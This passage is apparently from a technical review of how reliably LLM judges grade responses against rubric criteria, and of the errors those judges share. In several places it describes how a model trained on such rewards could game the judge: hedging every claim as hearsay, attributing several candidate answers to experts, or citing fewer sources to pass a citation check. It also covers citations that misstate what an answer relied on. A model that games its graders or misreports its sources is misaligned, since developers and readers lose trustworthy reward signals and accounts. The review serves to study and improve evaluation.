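GPT-4o's false negatives outnumbered its false positives by more than three to one. It gave full credit to only two thirds of the nuggets that the assessors fully credited, but when it did give full credit, the assessors agreed about seven times in eight. Its balanced accuracy was about 81%, and results were similar on the 20 topics with human-written nuggets. The main source of disagreement was the middle label, which GPT-4o used for 18.7% of nuggets and the assessors for 6.6%. Pradeep and colleagues caution that another prompt or model might behave differently, and they had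 no second assessor, so they could not measure how much people disagree with each other.

The same data show roughly how well such verdicts rank answers to one question, which reinforcement learning depends on. Pradeep and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two scorings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the nuggets held fixed, τ within a topic averaged 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means GPT-4o's marking and the assessor's put two answers in the same order about 83% of the time. When GPT-4o also wrote the nuggets, τ fell to 0.49, which corresponds to the same order about 75% of the time.

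Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, had nine experts mark 303 research reports that three commercial research agents wrote in answer to 101 prompts. Experts also wrote all 2,593 criteria. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked the same reports. Their agreement with the experts, measured by macro-F1, was between 0.72 and 0.76 when partial satisfaction counted as "not met", and between 0.53 and 0.57 when it was a separate label. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because three labels give more ways to disagree, but in both this study and the nugget study, judges and people disagreed most about partial credit.

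Most of the disagreements concerned implicit criteria, mainly because the rubrics contain so many of them. These criteria require something that the prompt doesn't ask for but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a treatment. Criteria about references and citations, and about combining information from several sources, caused slightly more disagreement relative to their number. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the judges had trouble deciding what counts as an adequate mention of a reference or an argument. Judges and experts disagreed less often on mandatory criteria than on optional ones, which is reassuring if a rubric puts most of its weight on a few required claims.

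RuVerBench took some of its criteria from this collection, yet its leading judges scored above 90. The statistics differ and the judges were newer, but more careful labelling probably also contributed to the higher scores. Peng and colleagues removed unclear criteria and rechecked every disputed label. Without these steps, some apparent judge errors come from ambiguous criteria or mistakes by the marker.

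The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, adding a few short examples to each criterion raised macro-F1 by one to three points. When a language model expanded the criteria with qualifiers and examples, macro-F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. The researchers think the expansion changed what the criteria meant.

For medical advice, the usual test is HealthBench (Arora and colleagues, 2025), which includes physicians' verdicts on whether chatbot replies meet certain criteria. Sharma and colleagues quote a macro-F1 of 0.709 for HealthBench's own grader. Newer models have not done clearly better. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) took the majority verdict of five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 799 HealthBench cases. Macro-F1 was 0.619 with the official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict.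 It was 0.689, the best of their six versions, with criteria that a model had reworded under instructions to add nothing new. Han and Kim ran the judges at low reasoning settings, so these models may be able to do better.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested three inexpensive LLM judges on 406 HealthBench cases, and the judges matched the physicians' majority on 70.4% to 79.6% of them. The physicians' labels limit this comparison, since there were 866 in total, or about two per case, and a "majority" is therefore often just two doctors who agree. Many of the criteria also concern professional judgment, such as whether a reply hedged suitably or asked for missing context, more than required claims.

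Another of their datasets is closer to required claims because its criteria check whether an answer contains a particular point. It contains 121 students' answers to four chemistry questions. The LLM judges matched the teaching assistants' labels on 76.1% to 79.2% of 819 criteria, and the decision model Jev matched them on 81.0%. Each criterion has only one label, so we can't tell how often two teaching assistants would have agreed.

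### Do judges make the same mistakes?

A developer who doesn't trust one judge can take a majority vote among several, or have a cheap judge pass its doubtful cases to a better one. Both methods depend on the judges making different errors. Suppose three judges are each right on 90% of criteria. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same 5% of criteria and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and adding more judges like these can't bring this below 5%.

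Peng and colleagues describe the overlap between the leading judges' errors as surprisingly low, at 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding sessions. They conclude that failures depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the criterion. However, these judges made few errors, so their errors would rarely coincide if they were independent. If overlap means the errors that two judges share as a percentage of all the errors that either makes, independence would give an overlap of only about 4% for reports and 7% for coding sessions. On that definition, a judge repeats more than a quarter of another's errors on reports, compared with about 7% by chance. A vote among these models would still correct many mistakes, but far fewer than if their errors were independent.

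Rao and Callison-Burch found much stronger overlap in mistakes made with high confidence. They took the 12 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all. Three LLM judges evaluated the same cases, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate if errors were independent was 50.3%, based on how often each LLM judge gave that answer on other cases with the same criterion and human label.

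That result applies to ratings such as "dull" or "interesting", and the human raters had disagreed among themselves on most of these cases, so some of Jev's apparent errors may be defensible. Neither reservation applies to the smaller test on HealthBench, where the criteria were yes-or-no and the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 cases. The LLM judges repeated Jev's mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected. Across all 92 of Jev's errors on HealthBench, confident or not, they repeated 55.8%, about twice the expected share.

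A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, shared fewer of its mistakes with the LLM judges. On the graded scales, the judges repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent. On HealthBench, they made 16 of 36 possible repeats, compared with about 9 expected. Of those 16, 13 were on Decider's six false positives and 3 on its six false negatives. Twelve errors are too few to prove anything, but if judges do tend to share false positives in particular, voting is least useful for preventing undeserved credit.

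Shared errors also explain why passing on doubtful cases, known as a cascade, gains so little accuracy. The cheap judge's verdict stands when its confidence is above a threshold, and a fallback judge decides the remaining cases. The cascade and the fallback agree on every case that reaches the fallback, so they can differ only on the cases that the cheap judge keeps:

gain over the fallback = share kept × (cheap judge's accuracy on kept cases − fallback's accuracy on kept cases)

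The difference in brackets is close to zero if the fallback would have repeated most of the cheap judge's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch replayed many such cascades from recorded verdicts. With Jev first and fast, lower-priced judges as the fallback, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when they chose the threshold with hindsight. Cascades did save money, and on HealthBench one roughly matched the best LLM judge at about 16% of the cost.

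The majority vote of the three LLM judges was 2.2 points less accurate than the best single judge on HealthBench and 2.8 points less accurate on the chemistry answers. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because the researchers used the same cases to identify which judge was best. A developer who doesn't know in advance which judge is best might still prefer the vote.

Asking the same judge several times removes only random variation. In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the improvement came within three to five votes, and more votes couldn't correct an error that the judge made every time.

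Because models share mistakes, agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Han and Kim tested this on 400 news summaries, which five judges rated from 1 to 5. They found the parts of the scoring guide on which the judges disagreed most and had a model clarify them. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's α, which, like κ, allows for chance. Agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (τ changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). The same problem can affect panels of stronger models, like the ones Zhang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues used to check their training judges. Such a panel will catch mistakes that only the training judge makes, but it will miss those that all the models share.

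### One criterion among many

The studies above differ in how many criteria the judge saw at once, and this can change the verdicts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The reply calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, found a violation when it received only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it received that rule along with 56 others.

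Liao and colleagues had six judges check 500 conversations against 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each judge checked the rules both in separate calls and all together in one call. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the rate of reported violations differed significantly between the two methods, and it was almost always lower in the combined call. Many of the largest differences were on style rules, such as "Be warm", but rates also shifted for some of the rules that OpenAI ranks highest, including one about preventing imminent harm. In one of their online examples, a reply urges someone who feels "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from a drunker friend. GPT-OSS-120B classified this as encouraging illegal behaviour when it checked the rule on illegal behaviour alone, but as safe behaviour when it checked all the rules together.

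They also counted how often a judge contradicted itself, for example by clearing a conversation under the full set of rules despite finding a violation in a separate call. The rate rose from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this rise occurs because more separate calls create more chances for a false alarm. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 2% of separate calls, a judge making 57 calls per conversation would raise at least one in about 68% of conversations. The comparison of single rules doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that judges become more lenient.

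The study had no human labels, so we can't tell whether the more lenient judgments were less accurate. A judge that sees only one criterion, such as "Be creative", may find fault too readily. Peng and colleagues, who had human labels, found that the effect of judging several criteria together depended on the material. With coding sessions, every model they tested scored lower once it had four or five criteria per call, often by 10 points or more. With research reports, the changes were small, and some scores rose while others fell. Most answers that must state required claims are much shorter than either, so judging their criteria together may reduce accuracy only modestly.

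Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict may also depend on the type of criterion. Liao and colleagues' rules mostly describe how a response should behave, and a judge that checks many of them hastily will tend to report no violations. When the criterion is a required claim, a hasty judge could just as easily report that the claim is missing. In Pradeep and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was given up to ten nuggets at a time and was stricter than the assessors.

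When Liao and colleagues made the judge write a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict, inconsistency fell in three of the six models and rose in two. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, worked better. They rewarded it when its verdict on the full set matched what its own separate verdicts implied, and its inconsistency on new conversations fell from 0.709 to 0.375. After training, the judge wrote longer reasoning and changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules. Because the training target came from the judge's own separate verdicts, it included any mistakes in them.

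The third remedy was to rewrite the rules. An automatic procedure searched for conversations where the judge's interpretations of the rules diverged, then revised the text to remove the ambiguity. The two best revisions stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. They made 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations consistent, but made 4.0% inconsistent. For a rubric of required claims, the simplest precaution is still to judge each criterion separately where the budget allows.

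### Responses written to pass

Nearly all of these samples come from models that had not been trained against the judge being tested. Agreement on such a sample depends on how common each kind of response is in it. Suppose 1 response in 50 praises the importance of Lind's trial without giving the result, and the judge always credits such responses. These errors lower agreement by only two percentage points. But if training rewarded such responses until they made up half of the policy's output, the same judge would be wrong at least half the time.

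*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a check under conditions closer to those of training. Two of its authors labelled 664 criteria on 100 responses from a policy in training, ten from each of ten points between steps 20 and 200. The training judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with them on 89.3% of the criteria (κ = 0.76). This is good evidence that the judge had not broken down over the run as a whole. But a gradual decline could easily go unnoticed in the combined figure, and there were only about 66 criteria for each point in training, which gives each a margin of error of at least seven percentage points either way.

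The agreement rate also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. Training a model on the judge's scores makes wording that the judge wrongly accepts more common and wording that it wrongly rejects rarer, so a judge whose errors are evenly balanced on a fixed sample can end up making mostly false positives.

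## Can judges tell asserting a claim from reporting that someone else made it?

A judge can have a high overall agreement rate and still count every response of the form "some people say so" as asserting the claim, so researchers have to check for this mistake separately.

Speaker commitment is how far a speaker or writer presents a claim as true. Every sentence below contains the claim "the bridge is closed", but only the first two commit the writer to it.

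| Sentence | Is the writer committed to X? |
|---|---|
| The bridge is closed. | Yes |
| Ann knows that the bridge is closed. | Yes |
| Ann says that the bridge is closed. | Not by this sentence alone |
| The bridge may be closed. | Only to its being possible |
| It is false that the bridge is closed. | No, the writer denies it |

A writer who thought the bridge was open could truthfully write "Ann says that it is closed", but would be unlikely to write "Ann knows that it is closed". The same difference appears in questions. Jiang and de Marneffe, in *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?*, point out that we assume someone who asks the question in their title believes that Florence is packed. We don't assume this if the person asks "Do you think" instead.

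Two collections of human-written text record such judgments. FactBank (2009) labels what the author and each person mentioned in the text present as true, so "Ann says that the bridge is closed" gets one label for Ann and another for the author. In *The CommitmentBank* (2019), de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser gathered 1,200 passages of ordinary discourse and asked people about each one, to study when readers still take a clause as the speaker's own view although it sits under a negation or inside a question. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested language models on FactBank's full task without training examples, and the models did poorly. A judge's task is easier because it needs to determine only the author's commitment to one given claim.

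### A teammate's error counted as one's own

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) corrects a mistake of this kind in Rodrigues's own work. A June 2026 preprint had reported that AI agents working in a team hallucinated more, meaning they contradicted the facts more often, when each agent received its teammates' full outputs. It attributed the rise to contamination, with one agent's error spreading to the others. Rodrigues has since withdrawn that claim. The June runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so the correction uses 1,832 outputs from a later, unpublished version of the experiment.

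In the main task, three agents planned a trip. A planner wrote the itinerary, a booking agent arranged flights and hotels, and an advisor covered weather and restaurants. The booking agent was given the wrong destination and airport and instructed to repeat them in every update. In one condition the agents exchanged no messages, and in the other each received everything its teammates wrote. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then compared each output with six facts about the trip and listed the facts that the output contradicted. It was instructed to count any incompatible statement as a contradiction.

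A planner that receives the booking agent's messages might write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task specifies Barcelona. This sentence is true and useful to the team, but a judge with these instructions flags it because it contains the wrong destination.

For the re-score, three judges from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba labelled how each output treated each fact, and the majority label counted.

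| Label | Meaning | Example, if the trip is to Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted wrong | The output gives or plans on a wrong value as its own | "Day 1: arrive in Lisbon" |
| Attributed | A wrong value appears only as what another agent or record says, or as one side of an open conflict | "The booking agent has Lisbon, which conflicts with our task" |
| Asserted correct | Every value given fits the fact | "Day 1: arrive in Barcelona" |
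| Absent | The output doesn't address the fact | "Pack a light jacket" |

If more than one label fitted, the judges had to use the one nearest the top of the table. An itinerary that sends the travellers to Lisbon therefore counts as "asserted wrong" even if it mentions Barcelona elsewhere.

Let H_A be the share of all pairs of an output and a fact with the label "asserted wrong", and H_T the share with the label "attributed". A judge that flags any incompatible statement measures their sum, H_M, the mention score. The difference between two conditions splits in the same way:

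ΔH_M = ΔH_A + ΔH_T

If messages lead agents to report more of each other's errors, the mention score goes up even when no agent adopts an error. With agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, this is close to what happened:

| Score | No messages | Full messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted wrong (H_A) | 0.1250 | 0.1042 | −0.0208 |
| Attributed (H_T) | 0.1483 | 0.3688 | +0.2204 |
| Mention (H_M) | 0.2733 | 0.4729 | +0.1996 |
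| Original judge | 0.2892 | 0.5542 | +0.2650 |

The messages appear to cause a large rise in errors when outputs are scored by mention, but there is no detectable rise when outputs are scored by assertion (the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0458 to +0.0041). The planner and the advisor produced 50 of the outputs written with full messages. The majority label for the destination was "attributed" in 49 of them and "asserted correct" in the other.

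The planner and advisor write five of every eight outputs that the judge sees, and the booking agent's error affects two of the six facts, the destination and the airport. If every planner and advisor output reported both wrong values without asserting them, the mention score would rise by 5/8 × 2/6, or 0.208, which is the most that reports alone can add. Their reports actually added 0.204.

The original judge's mistake came mainly from the question it was given. When Rodrigues merged "asserted wrong" and "attributed" into one label, the new judges' verdicts matched the original judge's flags fairly well (κ = 0.71). The same judges could therefore reproduce or avoid the mistake, depending on whether the two labels were separate. They also agreed well with each other about which values an output asserted (κ = 0.76). Using separate labels doesn't require the judge to read each output more than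 once.

However, no person has checked these labels yet, so the agreement could partly reflect mistakes that the judges share. Human labels for 120 outputs are still to come. All the outputs come from one experimental setup with 13 hand-written scenarios, eight about travel and five about software projects, and only ten of the Haiku travel trials had full messages. The prompts also told agents to flag conflicts, which encourages reporting, although the attributed share still rose when Rodrigues removed that instruction in later trials.

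Those later trials, from November 2026, leave some doubt about whether errors spread at all. Each condition had 40 trials, judged by two Claude models. The asserted score fell by 0.0505 if a fact counted only when both judges called it asserted, and rose by 0.0161 if one judge was enough. The labels are sometimes hard to tell apart, as in a planner's summary that gives the destination as Lisbon "(per Booking Agent)". In the original data, two of 40 teammate outputs from Llama agents did assert the wrong destination.

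The gap between the scores seems better supported than the exact size of the effect on the asserted score. The gap was even wider with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, in 16 trials per condition. When the agents could read each other's messages, the asserted score fell from 0.156 to 0.018 while the mention score rose from 0.345 to 0.573. A developer using the mention score would therefore have concluded that messages made the team much worse.

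A judge of required claims could make the same mistake with the opposite effect. It would reward a response that mentions the right value without endorsing it, whereas a judge that looks for errors penalises an output for mentioning a wrong one. This is an inference, because Rodrigues didn't test judges of required claims. The mistake may also be rarer with them, because a criterion worded "states that" is closer to a test of assertion than an instruction to flag any incompatible statement is.

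If judges give credit for reporting a claim without asserting it, a response can pass without answering the question. Suppose a question has one right answer and three plausible wrong ones. A response could attribute all four to various experts, and the judge would pass it whichever answer the criterion required.

### Accusations and hearsay

Some language models make this mistake even when they aren't told to count every mention. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2 list what 30 short passages state and what a reader could infer from them. People then marked each item as factual, deducible or wrong. The researchers also ran an entailment classifier, a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

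One passage reads "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing." The language model listed "girl steals" as a fact, and the classifier also classified it as following from the passage, but most of the human judges marked it wrong. In another passage, Robin knows that Kai wants her to like an outfit, and when Kai asks, Robin says that she loves it. The language model and the classifier both accepted that Robin loves the outfit, though she has an obvious reason to be polite.

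De Santis and colleagues call this a recurring failure but don't count how often it occurred. The language models date from 2024, and the task was to extract statements, which is harder than checking a given one. The classifier may also have simply been matching words. It gave high scores to fragments such as "Bar is at", apparently for this reason, and "girl steals" also shares its words with the accusation. In early tests, though, various models were only about 65% accurate at identifying whether an extracted statement was asserted, so the difficulty isn't confined to the classifier.

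People can also be quick to take a report as fact. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Ross and Pavlick that tested 137 verbs that introduce a claim and found that both people and the language model BERT tended to treat the claim as true. A judge that credits "Ann says X" may therefore be reproducing a human habit, and some human markers would give the same verdict.

What a model has already learned about a claim can also interfere. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) gives ten models a user's statement, such as "I believe that X", and asks whether the user believes X. The right answer doesn't depend on whether X is true, but with some verbs the models were up to 50 percentage points more accurate when X was true, and with others up to 14 points less accurate. The verbs tested included "was told" and "read online". Most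 required claims are true, so a judge with this weakness could err consistently in one direction, though the study didn't test models on grading responses.

Two other experiments measured how much a claim influences a model when presented as hearsay. Jhang gave models a situation and a hypothesis and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. It then gave them new information that made the hypothesis more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 combinations of a model and its settings, plainly stated information moved the probability in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of them, hearsay moved it 2.0 to 8.9 points less. The other two, GPT-OSS-120B and a small Qwen model, showed no clear difference.

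In the three combinations that Jhang tested first, adding "Someone said that" to a statement kept between about three quarters and nine tenths of the plain statement's effect. Part of the reduction came from cases where the probability moved the wrong way, which became more common in all three combinations, rising from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The phrase did affect the models, but in some of them it did more than slightly weaken the information's effect. Nobody has established how large the reduction should be, because the dataset records only the correct direction.

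Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tried to persuade 16 open models of false claims, such as that London is the capital of France. They phrased each claim in 19 ways and ranked the phrasings by how often they persuaded the models. "My brother believes" and "might be" were significantly less persuasive than a random ranking would predict, and "According to the World Factbook" was significantly more so. Neither "I've heard that" nor the plain statement differed significantly from a random ranking. The models had at most 30 billion parameters, so they are closer in size to the small judges that developers use in training than to today's best models.

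Neither experiment had models judge what a text asserts, and a model could be swayed by hearsay while still recognising it as hearsay. But the results suggest that models only partly distinguish asserting a claim from reporting it, and a yes-or-no verdict can hide even that partial distinction. If a judge scored the plain statement at 0.9 and the report at 0.75, both would pass a threshold of 0.5.

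### The rule that "John says X" does not entail X

The same problem arises in fact-checking. A fact-checker that splits a long answer into single claims shouldn't check X if the answer only said that John believes X. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present Claimify, a Microsoft system that does this splitting. The prompt that tests its output contains what they call the Statements and Actions Rule, under which a sentence such as "John reported X" doesn't entail X because it is about what John said or did. In their example, the fact that a podcast discusses how the programming assistant GitHub Copilot boosts developers' productivity doesn't entail that Copilot does so.

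The rule has two exceptions:

- The response attributes the information to an undefined source, as in "Based on the search results" or "According to" followed by a citation number.
- The response attributes the information to itself, as in "I know the following information".

In both cases the judge ignores the attribution and treats the rest as an ordinary statement. This is sensible, because neither phrase names another person whose view the response might be reporting without endorsing.

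Claimify also keeps the speaker when it splits a sentence. From "John highlights the importance of transparent communication", it should extract the claim that John highlights this, not the claim that transparent communication is important. The prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026), another claim-splitting method, similarly requires the model to keep the reporting verb and forbids it to rewrite reported intentions as events. A companion check looks for 27 words, including "said", "denied" and "warned" but not "tweeted" or "lied".

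The Microsoft rule may be too strict for required claims. It covers "John found X" as well as "John reported X", although "found" usually suggests that the writer accepts the result. One answer in Metropolitansky and Larson's data traced the theory of relativity to "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed". An automatic step extracted the part about light as a standalone claim, and they counted this as an error because it turned one person's viewpoint into a general statement. But "recognition", like "knows", implies that the writer accepts the claim. A writer who doubted it would have chosen "belief" or "assumption". If a rubric required the response to state that the speed of light is constant, most teachers would give credit, but a judge that followed the rule strictly would return a false negative.

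It can also be unclear where a report ends. Another answer cited CNN in a sentence that praised solar power as a remedy for climate change and predicted that it could dominate the US grid within ten years. The prediction might be CNN's or the writer's own. Claimify sets such sentences aside when the context doesn't show whose claim it is. A judge used in training can't do that because it has to return a verdict on every criterion.

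The prompt with the rule matched the researchers' own labels on 75 of 80 claims, whereas an entailment classifier matched them on 48 or 68, depending on how much context it received. This is good evidence for the prompt as a whole but little evidence for the rule itself, since the classifier struggled mainly with missing context and complicated claims.

### When should a report count?

A response that reports a claim without endorsing it fails some criteria and meets others, depending on what the rubric's author wanted.

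| Criterion | "Engineers say the bridge is unsafe." | "Engineers say the bridge is unsafe, but they are wrong." |
|---|---|---|
| States that the bridge is unsafe | Disputed | Not met |
| Mentions the concern that the bridge is unsafe | Met | Met |
| States that engineers consider the bridge unsafe | Met | Met |
| Advises the reader to avoid the bridge | Not met | Not met |

If a criterion begins with "Mentions", a response only has to cover the claim, not assert it. A good essay on a controversy should set out views its writer rejects, and a judge that required assertion would mark it down for doing so. If a criterion is about what engineers think, reporting their view is itself the required assertion. Advice should assert the claim directly, because someone about to drive across the bridge needs a warning, and a summary of opinions leaves the decision to them.

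The disputed case is the hardest and also the most common form of required claim. It raises the same question as the "some writers say" response about James Lind. If the judge never gave credit for reported claims, the reward would favour responses that drop their sources and state everything as fact. Rodrigues points out a similar problem with mention scores, which would rate an agent that silently overwrote a teammate's error above one that reported the conflict.

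If the judge always gave credit for reported claims, a response could put "some people say" before every claim and leave the reader with a list of opinions. Reporting a health agency's recommendation without any sign of doubt comes close to endorsing it, while reporting what an unnamed person said does not. For criteria that begin with "States that", it seems reasonable to credit a report if the response relies on the claim or presents its source as authoritative, and to refuse credit if the response leaves the question open. Careful markers will still sometimes disagree, because this requires judging tone.

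A developer could ask the judge whether the response asserts the claim, attributes it to someone else, denies it or leaves it out, rather than whether it meets the criterion. A short program, rather than the judge, would then convert that label into credit based on the kind of criterion. For example, "attributed" would earn full credit for "Mentions" and none for "Advises". Nobody has tested this scheme on required claims, and the judge would still have to classify borderline sentences. But the developer could see how often the trained model earned reward by attributing the claim to someone else, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show.

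## Do judges notice when a claim is tied to the wrong person or source?

A response can assert a required claim in its own voice and still tie it to the wrong person or source. This happens in three main ways, and a judge that compares only content can miss all of them.

| Error | Example | Why a judge might give credit | What the criterion must require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | "James Cook's 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective against scurvy." | The year, the remedy and the result all match | That the response credits the trial to James Lind |
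| Unsupported citation | The plain statement about Lind, followed by a citation of a page about shipbuilding | The sentence states the whole claim | That the cited document supports the claim |
| False account of origin | "I took this from the article you sent", when the model would have given the same answer without the article | The article does contain the claim | That the response is right about what its answer depended on |

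A judge can detect a wrong name using only the response and the criterion. To check a citation, it also needs the cited document. To check a claim about where an answer came from, it needs the answer the model would have given without the article. Rewording the criterion can't make up for this material when it is missing.

### The right finding under the wrong name

The simplest protection is to put the right name in the criterion. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested checklists that do this. The researchers prepared security reports on 12 invented cloud systems, planted flaws in some, and had Claude models mark each report against a checklist. A report passed only if it met every item. For each system, one flawed report described a real security problem but attributed it to the wrong resource. Using hand-written checklists of six items, the models caught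 all 12 of these reports and every other planted flaw in that set.

In one system, a storage account called datalake01 exposed payroll files to the public, but the flawed report attributed the exposure to another account, backups02. A separate checklist item required the report to attribute the exposure to datalake01. The judge marked that item "not met", along with three others, including the main item, which also named datalake01. The report would therefore have failed even without the separate item.

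Asgari and colleagues also had a model write general checklists for conversation summaries and for answers based on documents. Both include an item on whether the text credits each statement to the person who made it. The study reports accuracy only for whole checklists, so how much these items help is unknown. After a model revised the document checklist to fit 48 human labels, its attribution item was written to excuse responses that cited the wrong passage number for correct content.

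A swapped name may be harder to notice than an invented fact, because the rest of the claim still matches the source. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge of the same name to decide whether a source document supports a claim. When explaining how they targeted the judge's weak points, they mention accuracies of 42% on claims that swap one person or thing for another and 78% on fabricated claims, but only as an example and without sample sizes. In one plain case, the judge rejected a claim that Marie Curie discovered penicillin when the source named Alexander Fleming.

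Most training rewards are weighted sums, so how many points a response loses for a wrong name depends on how the author divides the claim into parts. The table shows the points a judge that makes no mistakes would give three responses about the 1747 trial.

| Rubric | Credits Lind | Credits nobody | Credits Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| "States that James Lind's 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective" (5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
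| "States that a 1747 trial found citrus fruit effective" (3) and "Names James Lind as the person who ran that trial" (2) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The same two criteria, and "Credits that trial to someone other than Lind" (−2) | 5 | 3 | 1 |

With the single criterion, a judge that overlooks the name gives the Cook response all 5 points. Splitting the claim makes the judge consider the name separately, which probably makes the error harder to miss. But the Cook response then gets 3 points even when every verdict is right, the same as a response that names nobody, so the rubric needs a penalty to separate the two, as it does for a denial. The criterion about the name also has to mention the trial. If it were only "Names James Lind", a response that called Lind a naval surgeon and credited the trial to Cook would pass.

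### Citations that do not support the sentence

Researchers have studied unsupported citations more than wrong names, largely because search engines now write answers with references. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets in which people had judged whether a cited passage supports a claim. Half of the test claims in each dataset were supported. The published error rates imply that GPT-4, even when it reasoned before answering, accepted 16% to 53% of the unsupported claims and rejected 7% to 28% of the supported ones, depending on the dataset. The worst results came from questions written by experts in specialised fields. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about 13,000 examples brought its macro-F1 to around 0.80.

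Li and colleagues read 321 wrong verdicts from GPT-3.5 to find out why judges fail, and attributed 66% of them to poor handling of detail. Among the false positives in that group, the judge missed a detail of the claim in 43% of cases and drew a connection that the evidence didn't justify in 41%. In one example, the judge treated evidence that a man seemed to have fallen out of favour with the regime as equivalent to the claim that he was a traitor to his party.

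Another 27% of the errors arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page and the judge had seen only an extract. Some of these may not be real mistakes by the judge. In one example, the claim was that Kellie Pickler won a season of a dancing competition, and the extract gave the winners as "Pickler and her partner". The annotators labelled the claim "not attributable", apparently because the extract didn't include her first name. The judge treated the two names as the same person, and many readers would agree. The measured rate at which a judge accepts wrong names therefore depends partly on how strictly the annotators treated names.

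When Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 stricter instructions to check every factual detail, it made fewer false positives but more false negatives, with little overall gain.

Later judges do better, at least those trained for the task. On ClearFacts, a test of 1,590 claims, Yuan and colleagues list macro-F1 scores of 81.2 for MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) and about 84 for ClearCheck (8 billion). SEVA (3 billion) scored 69.0, close to GPT-4o mini's 69.8. SEVA accepted 25.4% of the unsupported claims and rejected 35.9% of the supported ones. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from AttributionBench because the claims differ, and none comes from a leading model of late 2026.

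Besides a verdict, SEVA lists which words of the claim correspond to which words of the source, and gives its reasoning step by step. Yuan and colleagues report an "alignment quality" of 0.997 for these lists, but the scoring rule checks only whether the judge filled in each field, used an allowed label, and kept its quotations within certain lengths. A quotation that doesn't appear in the source, or has nothing to do with the claim, could get full marks. A developer who wants to rely on these quotations can at least use a short program to check that they appear in the source.

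In 2025 the RAGTIME evaluation applied Mayfield and colleagues' rule, which ties credit for a claim to its citation, to systems that write reports from news stories in four languages (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). Assessors compared 24,399 report sentences with the nuggets and found that 9,485 mentioned at least one. A nugget counts as covered only if citations support the sentence that mentions it, and each cited document must fully support the sentence by itself.

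This rule can also catch a wrong name that the nugget check missed. If the sentence crediting Cook cites a history of Lind's trial, it fails the citation check because the history doesn't support it. If it cites a web page that wrongly credits him, it passes, and only the nugget check can catch the error.

The extra check also makes errors. Because of a mistake in assigning the work, people judged only 17,071 of the 25,032 pairs of a sentence and a cited document, and GPT-5 Mini judged the rest. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had also judged, GPT-5 Mini's precision was 0.815 and its recall 0.814. If half of those pairs were supported, it accepted nearly one in five of the unsupported ones. Errors also add up when a sentence has several citations. At that recall, and if errors are independent, a sentence with two good citations would pass only about 66% of the time. A model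 trained on a reward that includes this check could gain by citing one document per sentence, even where a second would help the reader.

### Where the answer came from

A citation can support a sentence and still mislead the reader about how the model produced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced it. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a retrieved page that happens to agree. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as one from a model that did use the page. They call this post-rationalisation and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment. Some systems write the answer first and look for citations afterwards, so their citations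 can't show how the answer was produced.

For most required claims this doesn't matter. A reader who wants to know about scurvy, for example, needs a true statement and a source that supports it. It does matter when the reader treats the response as independent confirmation, because a model that agrees with a user's answer only because the user suggested it adds no evidence.

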